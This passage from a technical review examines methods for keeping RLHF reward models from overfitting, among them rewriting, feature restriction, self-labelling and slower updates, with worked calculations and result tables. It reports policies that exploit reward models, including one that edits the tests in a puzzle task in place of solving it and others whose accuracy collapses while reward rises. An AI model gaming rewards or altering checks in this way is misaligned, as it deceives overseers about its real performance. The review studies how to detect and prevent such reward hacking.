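Baldo and colleagues then built about 15,000 new pairs from the policy's own responses. The preferred response in each pair had a high score from the old reward model and none of the known bad habits, while the other had at least one of them. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 examples, retrained the reward model and trained a policy against it.

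The new reward model was 78.6% accurate on test pairs, compared with 78.5% before. Scores on MindEval, a test of mental health conversations, again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the habits the policy exploited this time were new.

| Study | Data added to the reward model's training | How the reward model was tested | Fixed or retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Swapped responses | Selecting responses, training a policy on ranked pairs | Fixed |
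| Wu and colleagues | Paraphrases | Selecting responses, fine-tuning on the best | Fixed |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Edits and swapped responses | Selecting responses | Fixed |
| Baldo and colleagues | Pairs without and with known bad habits | Reinforcement learning | Retrained once, then fixed |

One round of retraining on targeted pairs therefore wasn't enough, although more frequent rounds might do better. The old reward model also helped choose the preferred responses, so some of its errors may have passed to the new one.

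The source of the labels is another reason for caution. In Liu and colleagues' original data, the preferred response was the longer one about 60% of the time, so length was only a moderately useful clue. Under the reference rule, features that identify who wrote the response can be far more reliable clues.

Swapping would weaken such clues but not remove them. In the earlier example, "Sure!" appears in 5% of winning responses (the teacher's) and 95% of losing ones (the policy's). If we add eight comparisons between an on-topic and an off-topic response for every original pair, the greeting appears in 45% of all winners and 55% of all losers. But a reward model could still get every comparison right by checking relevance first and using the greeting only when both responses are on topic, because the swapped pairs don't contradict that rule.

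### Can alterations leak into a policy's writing?

Text augmentation can leak too, because language models add their own stylistic patterns to text they rewrite. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that classifiers were more likely to guess that a text's author was older after a language model rewrote it.

If developers paraphrase only the references, the rewriter's style appears only in winning responses. The reward model can learn to favor that style, and the policy can then learn to imitate it, much as GAN generators copied alterations made only to the real images.

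Rewriting both responses avoids this imbalance. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used the same principle to measure what reward models respond to. They found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever change they asked for, and that such side effects shifted the rewards.

Suppose that a cheerful response scores 1.0, and that cheerfulness adds 0.3 to a score and the rewriter's polish adds 0.5. Rewriting the response to be gloomy gives 1.0 - 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2, so cheerfulness seems to lower the score. Rewriting it again to be cheerful gives 1.5. Comparing the two rewrites recovers the correct difference of 0.3, because both contain the polish. This works if the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on whether the response is cheerful.

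However, training a reward model only on rewritten text gives it no examples of the policy's actual wording. Developers could rewrite the policy's responses before scoring them, but the rewriter might then turn clumsy answers into polished ones, and the policy would earn no extra reward for writing better. This would be easier than in a GAN in one respect, because a policy in reinforcement learning needs only a score, whereas Karras and colleagues had to use differentiable alterations so that gradients could reach the generator.

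Rewriting only some of the pairs preserves feedback on the original wording, but it also preserves source features. Suppose that the rewriter removes every "Sure!" and processes 80% of responses from both authors. The greeting then remains in 1% of the teacher's responses and 19% of the policy's. If the reward model can't tell which responses the rewriter has processed, the ideal bonus for leaving out the greeting is

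log(0.99/0.81) - log(0.01/0.19) = 3.15

This is less than the 5.89 without rewriting, but more than the 1.79 for a correct answer in the earlier example. Even if the rewriter processes 95% of responses, the bonus is 2.99, because the greeting is still 19 times as common in the policy's text. With a small pool, rarer greetings would be harder to learn from, but more data would restore the preference. Augmentation therefore mainly reduces memorization.

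A strong consistency penalty would remove this bonus altogether, but it would also let the policy keep the greeting or use it more often. One "Sure!" is harmless, but users may tire of seeing it at the start of every answer. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy would limit new patterns of this kind, but not those the policy already had.

### Source features that survive rewriting

Consistency regularization can remove a reward model's reliance only on features that paraphrasing changes. If a feature is the same in a response and all its paraphrases, a score based on that feature has a consistency penalty of zero. Paraphrases preserve correctness if they are accurate, but they also preserve many of the policy's habits.

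Suppose that the policy ends 70% of its answers by offering further help, the teacher does so 10% of the time, and the offers have no value to the user. A paraphrase would reword the offer but keep it. By the formula for the ideal score, leaving it out is worth

log(0.9/0.3) - log(0.1/0.7) = 3.04

The reward model could ignore wording completely and still rank a wrong answer without the offer above a correct answer with it.

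Real text contains many features that survive rewriting. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained classifiers to recognize which of seven language models had written a passage about financial risk. A classifier trained on the original passages was 98.7% accurate on new originals, 53.1% on paraphrases and 29.0% on passages rewritten in the style of company filings. Another classifier, trained on examples of the same kinds of rewriting, was at least 99.3% accurate on rewritten passages.

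A reward model trained with paraphrases is like the second classifier. Paraphrasing may disrupt the clues it used before, but the model can learn the remaining clues during training. Sun and colleagues saw the same with their classifiers trained on paraphrases. In another of their tests, classifiers given only the first token were right about half the time, so openings are informative, but removing them would leave plenty of other evidence.

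Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found a related effect in language models that judge pairs of answers. These judges tend to prefer their own answers, even wrong ones. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms reduced this bias. But when the judge first paraphrased the competing answer, so that both were in its own style, the bias became stronger. Once the styles matched, the judge apparently chose the answer whose content it agreed with.

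A reward model learns from labels rather than its own judgments, so content could guide it better. If the teacher is more often correct, hiding differences in style leaves correctness as one of the main clues. But the teacher's choice of topics, examples and level of detail would also remain.

### An adaptive rewriting rate

Karras and colleagues adjusted the strength of augmentation to the amount of overfitting. A text version could use the gap between the training margin and the held-out margin:

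1. Set the rewriting rate p to 0, and hold out some prompts and their references.
2. Train the reward model on fresh pairs. With probability p, rewrite both responses in a pair with the same rewriter.
3. Every few updates, have the current policy answer the held-out prompts, and calculate R_v from unaltered training and held-out pairs.
4. If R_v is above a target, such as 0.2, raise p by 0.05. If it is below the target, lower p by 0.05. Keep p between 0 and 0.8.

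For example, if the average margin is 3.0 on training pairs and 2.5 on held-out pairs, R_v is 0.17, which is below the target, so p falls. Because R_v is noisy when there are few held-out pairs, p should change only when R_v is clearly above or below the target. At a rate of 0.4, a batch of 256 pairs would need about 205 rewritten responses.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this on a text reward model. The target, the step and the upper limit are guesses based on the image experiments. For tasks with checkable answers, a program could discard any rewrite that changes the answer, but this check isn't possible for most writing tasks.

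Baldo and colleagues' main method, Dynalize, is also adaptive, but it adjusts penalties instead of the reward model's training data. Every five steps, a language model examines 32 of the policy's responses for habits that the reward model seems to favor. Another model then checks all new responses for these habits, and each habit it finds lowers that response's reward by 0.5. Late in training, the counselor averaged 3.84 on MindEval with these penalties and 3.39 without them.

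Another untested option is to adapt the method of Jiang and colleagues, which presents some generated images as real. For text, a second policy response would sometimes replace the reference. This requires no rewriting, so it can't damage a response, but it reduces the bonuses for useful and useless differences alike. If the reference were replaced in 20% of pairs, the bonus for leaving out "Sure!" would fall from 5.89 to about 4.15, and the bonus for a correct answer from 1.79 to about 1.25.

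The adaptive rewriting rule has a more serious blind spot. If the reward model relies entirely on "Sure!", it does equally well on training and held-out pairs. R_v is then near 0, and the rule turns rewriting off. A second control could measure how much scores change under rewriting:

S = average |r(response) - r(rewritten response)| / average margin

Developers could strengthen the consistency penalty if S is high, unless rewriting has made responses clearer or less accurate, in which case a high S is appropriate. They could use deliberately edited pairs to limit the penalty's strength. If the reward model begins to give "1,240 minutes" the same score as "1,440 minutes", the penalty is too strong.

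## Does it help to restrict inputs, labels or update speed?

Developers can limit which parts of a response the reward model sees, change how they label responses, or train the model less often, instead of altering the responses themselves. Researchers have tried all three, mostly to stabilize training or to stop policies from exploiting their rewards, but few of their experiments measured overfitting.

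### Showing the discriminator less

VARL, the method from *Right in the Right Way* that combines an automatic check with mostly human demonstrations, shows its discriminator only selected features of each output. The reward is

reward = C × D(features)

where C is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is the estimated probability that the output is a demonstration. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks, so it can't outscore a correct one as it could in the "Sure!" example.

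The only policy outputs used to train VARL's discriminator are those that pass the check. If the demonstrations pass too, the discriminator can't use correctness to distinguish them from policy outputs, so it learns the other differences between them. The constraining sets in the robot experiments also held skill roughly constant, but they were used to train the discriminator to ignore the remaining differences, whereas VARL rewards the policy for removing them.

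| Task | Check | What the discriminator sees | Before | With VARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in Python programs | Unit tests | The problem, the buggy program and the fix | 50% | 65% |
| Writing stories | A language model compares the story with a human one | A short description of plot, style and tone | 2% | 22% |
| Solving arithmetic puzzles | Tests that the policy can edit | The submitted files | 20% | 60% |

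The percentages are the share of bugs fixed, the share of comparisons won against human stories, and the share of puzzles truly solved.

Training on the check alone fixed about as many bugs, but the policy rewrote whole programs where a person would have changed a few lines. It also won slightly more story comparisons, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. On the puzzles, the policy learned to edit the tests instead of doing the arithmetic. It did this more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from its starting point, while VARL's policy did so 1% of the time.

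In another version, the discriminator's score was the whole reward. On bug fixing, the policy learned to make small edits like those of human programmers, but its accuracy did not improve. The labels were not the obstacle, because this discriminator also trained on the policy's wrong fixes. If 99% of human fixes and 50% of the policy's fixes pass the tests, the ideal score for correctness is

log(0.99/0.5) - log(0.01/0.5) = 4.6

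which is a strong incentive. The discriminator had 22,000 training examples, yet it apparently learned to recognize the size of an edit and not whether the program worked. The ideal score therefore shows what the labels would reward, but a real network may learn only the easier part of it.

### Who chooses the features?

In VARL, the developer chooses the features for each task. For bug fixing, the researchers removed only the policy's written reasoning, because the human fixes had none and its presence would have revealed which fixes came from the policy. For stories, they had another language model write the descriptions.

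When the discriminator saw the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length. The length of the policy's stories then fluctuated widely during training, and the stories did worse with the judge. Removing length from PARED's list of features had a similar benefit. Both restrictions hid a source feature, so these results give little evidence about whether the restrictions also reduced memorization.

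Hiding too much from the discriminator also causes problems. If it saw only the solution file in the puzzle task, it could not detect edited tests. The policy could then submit a plausible but wrong formula along with a test that accepts anything.

A useless feature can also reduce accuracy, even though wrong answers earn nothing. Suppose that rewriting a program fixes the bug 80% of the time but gets a D of 0.2, while a small edit works 50% of the time and gets a D of 0.5. The average reward is 0.16 for rewriting and 0.25 for small edits, so the policy will learn to make small edits even though they fix the bug less often. That may be worthwhile if programmers value small edits, but not if D reflects a meaningless habit.

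*Right in the Right Way* evaluates these choices by the policy's performance and does not report the discriminator's accuracy on held-out demonstrations. A music experiment by Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) bears more directly on memorization. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, they trained a policy to play chords along with a live melody. When they rewarded only harmony and a few basic rules, the policy kept repeating a few safe chords. Their method, GAPT, adds a discriminator that compares the policy's chords with those in real songs.

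| Discriminator | Diversity of the chords | Melody in harmony with the chords |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 47.6% |
| Sees chords only | 26.6 | 49.7% |
| Sees melody and chords | 23.5 | 46.7% |

Diversity is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns, and real songs score 27.9. The discriminator given more input was less useful. Wu and colleagues suspect that it memorized which chords go with which melody in the training songs, much as a text reward model can memorize the reference answer to a prompt. They did not test the discriminator on held-out songs, so their only evidence for this explanation is the policy's performance.

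Hiding the prompt from a text reward model would prevent the same kind of memorization, but the model could then no longer score responses on whether they answer the question.

### Labeling by correctness

VARL still labels outputs by their source. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, label them by correctness instead. Their reward model reads a math problem, the known answer and a response. After scoring the policy's 16 responses to a problem, it trains on one new pair:

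1. A rule-based program compares the final answer in each response with the known answer.
2. One of the responses that the program accepts becomes the better response.
3. An assistant language model rewrites this response so that it reaches a wrong answer.
4. The program checks the rewrite. If it still accepts the answer, the assistant tries again.
5. The reward model trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss.

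Cooper needs the rewriting step, even though the policy writes plenty of wrong answers itself, because the program is reliable only when it accepts an answer. In a test on 1,098 responses, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct, or 96%. It rejected the other 738, including 204 correct ones, often because the answer was in an unexpected format. If Cooper used rejected responses as the worse half of each pair, about 28% of those labels could be wrong.

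The same weakness affects step 4. The program identified only 63% of the correct answers in the test as correct, so if the assistant fails to make a response wrong, the check may miss this about a third of the time.

Cooper also doesn't fully separate correctness from authorship, because the policy writes every better response and the assistant writes every worse one. The assistant is a copy of the policy made before training, so their styles are similar at first but can diverge as the policy trains. A reward model that recognized the assistant's style could rank the pairs correctly without checking the mathematics.

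This shortcut would do less direct damage than a penalty on "Sure!" because it would raise the scores of all the policy's responses by about the same amount, and GRPO cancels such a shift. But the reward model would learn little about correctness from those pairs. One untested remedy is to have the assistant rewrite each correct response twice, keeping the answer in one version and changing it in the other.

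Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with a frozen copy of the same reward model and with the program alone. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks. The averages were recalculated from the individual scores because the published average for Qwen with the frozen reward model (38.9) does not match them.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
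| No reinforcement learning | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Program alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With the frozen reward model, Qwen's accuracy collapsed after about 120 steps, while its rewards rose almost to the maximum. Cooper prevented the collapse, but it did only half a point better than the program that supplied its labels. The case for a learned reward is therefore modest for problems that such a program can check.

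The researchers also tested the reward model directly on VerifyBench, a separate set of labeled responses. Its accuracy stayed near 89.7% throughout training, so frequent updates on small batches did not damage its general ability. But the frozen reward model scored 89.4% on the same benchmark, and the policy still learned to exploit it, so a high score doesn't guarantee reliable rewards.

Memorizing answers was probably a smaller risk than usual here, because the reward model always receives the known answer as input. But training made ten passes over 10,000 problems, and the paper doesn't compare accuracy on new pairs with accuracy on the training pairs.

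### Can a reward model label its own training data?

For open-ended writing, no program supplies the labels. Two recent methods use the reward model's own scores instead, so they need neither references nor human judgments.

R2M, from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, samples eight responses to each prompt from the policy. It then trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. Both come from the same policy, so the reward model can't learn to tell them apart by which policy wrote them.

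The label also adds no outside information about quality. Suppose the reward model gives "1,240 minutes" a score of 1.2 and the correct "1,440 minutes" a score of 0.4. It then labels the wrong answer as the better response, and the update widens the gap between the scores. The reward model can correct this error only if what it learns from other pairs outweighs the effect of this update.

Errors that affect many pairs are therefore the most dangerous. If the longer response gets the higher score in 75% of pairs, the net push toward length is 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5, whether or not longer responses are better. An error tends to grow if it is common and may fade if it is rare. Gauthier and colleagues analyzed a similar feedback loop, but here the wrong labels come directly from the reward model.

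R2M adds new information by using the policy's internal activations as an input. The researchers found that these activations are related to preference labels. The next table shows win rates in percent for training with GRPO.

| Reward model | Llama 8B, chat | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5 | 75.2 |
| Trained further on existing preference data beforehand | 31.5 | 66.3 |
| Updated on its own labels, without activations | 32.0 | 67.0 |
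| R2M | 35.6 | 81.0 |

Without the activations, updating the reward model on its own labels helped slightly with chat but hurt summaries by 8 points. Further training on existing preference data hurt summaries just as much, so self-reinforcing errors may not be the cause. In a related test, replacing the activations with random noise lowered the win rate on chat from 34.5% to 25.4%, so the improvement depends on what the activations contain.

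R2M's reward model also became more accurate on 1,024 held-out preference pairs. The original model ranked 72.3% correctly, compared with 77.4% after training with a Qwen policy and 78.6% with a Llama policy. This is direct evidence that it generalized, although the pairs did not come from the current policy.

R2M trains only the scoring layer and a small module that reads the activations, but memorization is still possible. The chat experiment produced about 6,400 pairs, and by Cover's formula a scoring layer with 4,096 features could fit almost any labels on that many pairs.

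### When two answers are equally good

Always pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one creates a problem when all the responses are equally good. In an example from *The Flip Side of RLHF*, the prompt asked for the topic of a passage, and the policy answered "Color cinematography" in one response and "Color motion-picture photography" in another. Both are correct, but the reward model scored them 7.47 and 7.72. Training on them as a pair would teach the reward model to prefer one wording for no reason.

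The paper's method, SAVE, adds a component that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to each prompt. Responses that score above the prediction become positive examples, and those below become negative ones. In the example, the prediction was 5.38, so both answers counted as positive and the reward model did not have to separate them.

SAVE also discards responses whose scores are too close to the prediction. In the main experiments, the minimum distance started at log 3 (about 1.1 points) and shrank to zero by the middle of training, after which SAVE kept every response.

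However, the prediction doesn't establish whether an answer is correct. If the policy gave only those two answers, each half the time, their average score would be 7.59. An accurate prediction would then fall between their scores, and one correct answer would become a negative example. The distance filter would remove both answers early in training but neither later.

The researchers measured the reward model's average accuracy on six public benchmarks, using two different policies to write the responses.

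| Training of the reward model | Qwen2.5 3B policy | Qwen3 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Highest score against lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Group's actual average as the dividing line | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

More training on existing preference data gave a score of 76.4, which SAVE beat by 0.3 to 0.9 points. Letting the policy change during training added 0.3 to 0.8 points, which suggests fresh samples helped somewhat.

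The poor result from using the group's actual average is puzzling. SAVE trains its predictor to match that average, so an accurate predictor should produce similar labels. The paper concludes that a learned prediction is essential but doesn't explain why the results differ so much.

These benchmarks test the reward model directly, but they don't compare its accuracy on the self-labeled training pairs with its accuracy on new pairs. The claim that highest-against-lowest training overfits to wording is based on the weak benchmark results and the cinematography example.

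| Method | How it chooses the better response | New information | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rule | The reference always wins | The reference author's text | Learning to recognize the author |
| Cooper | A program accepts the answer | The known answer | Learning to recognize the rewriter |
| R2M | Highest score in the group | The policy's activations | Reinforcing common errors |
| SAVE | Score above the prompt's expected score | Fresh responses, but no outside judgment | Reinforcing common errors |

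### Updating less often

GAPT restricts how often the discriminator trains. During the first 200 policy updates, it trains once every five updates. After that, it trains only when its average reward to the policy over the last three updates is above 1.0. In a run of 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator trained 40 times during the first 200 and 27 times during the remaining 800.

GAPT's threshold keeps the discriminator frozen until it tends to mistake the policy's chords for real ones. GAPT uses the reward formula from the robot experiments, -log(1 - D), where D is now the estimated probability that the chords come from a real song. A discriminator that can only guess (D = 0.5) gives a reward of 0.69, while reaching the threshold of 1.0 requires a D of 0.63.

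Training the discriminator less often limits memorization because it trains on each real example fewer times. One of GAPT's datasets has about 727 training songs and supplies 30% of the examples. If each discriminator update uses 384 real examples in these proportions, 67 updates use each of these songs about 11 times. Training after every policy update would use each one about 158 times.

The drawback is that the discriminator can become outdated. In the second phase, it trained on average once every 30 policy updates. If the policy finds a way to exploit it, the reward rises, and the discriminator resumes training once the average reward passes 1.0. But it would not correct an exploit that raises the average from 0.7 to 0.95.

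Waiting also allows a larger sample pool. Five policy updates produce 1,920 sets of chords, but GAPT's published algorithm trains the discriminator only on those from the latest update. Using all 1,920 would give the discriminator more data per update, although some would be slightly out of date.

VARL also pauses its discriminator, in this case whenever its accuracy on the latest batch is 80% or higher. As with r_t in the GAN experiments, neither rule distinguishes a strong discriminator that has found real differences from one that has memorized the demonstrations. Pausing stops further memorization but doesn't undo it, and the policy keeps training on the paused discriminator's scores. A rule based on held-out references, such as pausing when R_v is high, could separate the two cases, but none of these studies tried one.

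GAPT also uses label smoothing to reduce overfitting. Ordinary training pushes D toward 1 for real songs and toward 0 for the policy's chords. With the standard form of smoothing at GAPT's strength of 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05, so the discriminator gains nothing by becoming more certain than that. The equivalent for a Bradley-Terry reward model would be

loss = -0.95 log sigmoid(d) - 0.05 log sigmoid(-d)

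where d is the score of the better response minus that of the worse one. This loss is lowest when d is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, whereas the ordinary loss keeps rewarding a wider gap. Smoothing limits the reward model's confidence, but the model can still memorize every pair and score it with a gap of 2.94. In the GAN experiments of Jiang and colleagues, a similar correction helped only slightly.

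GAPT's chords were nearly as varied as those in real songs, and 12 experienced musicians rated it higher on average than two earlier systems. But Wu and colleagues did not test it without the pauses or without label smoothing, so the improvement could come entirely from having a discriminator. They also report the discriminator's accuracy only on training data.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* varied the size of the updates and measured the reward model itself. Lowering the learning rate for most of the network from 1e-6 to 1e-7 raised the reward model's average benchmark accuracy from 76.4% to 76.7%. With a slightly different setting for the component that predicts average scores, the two rates gave the same result.
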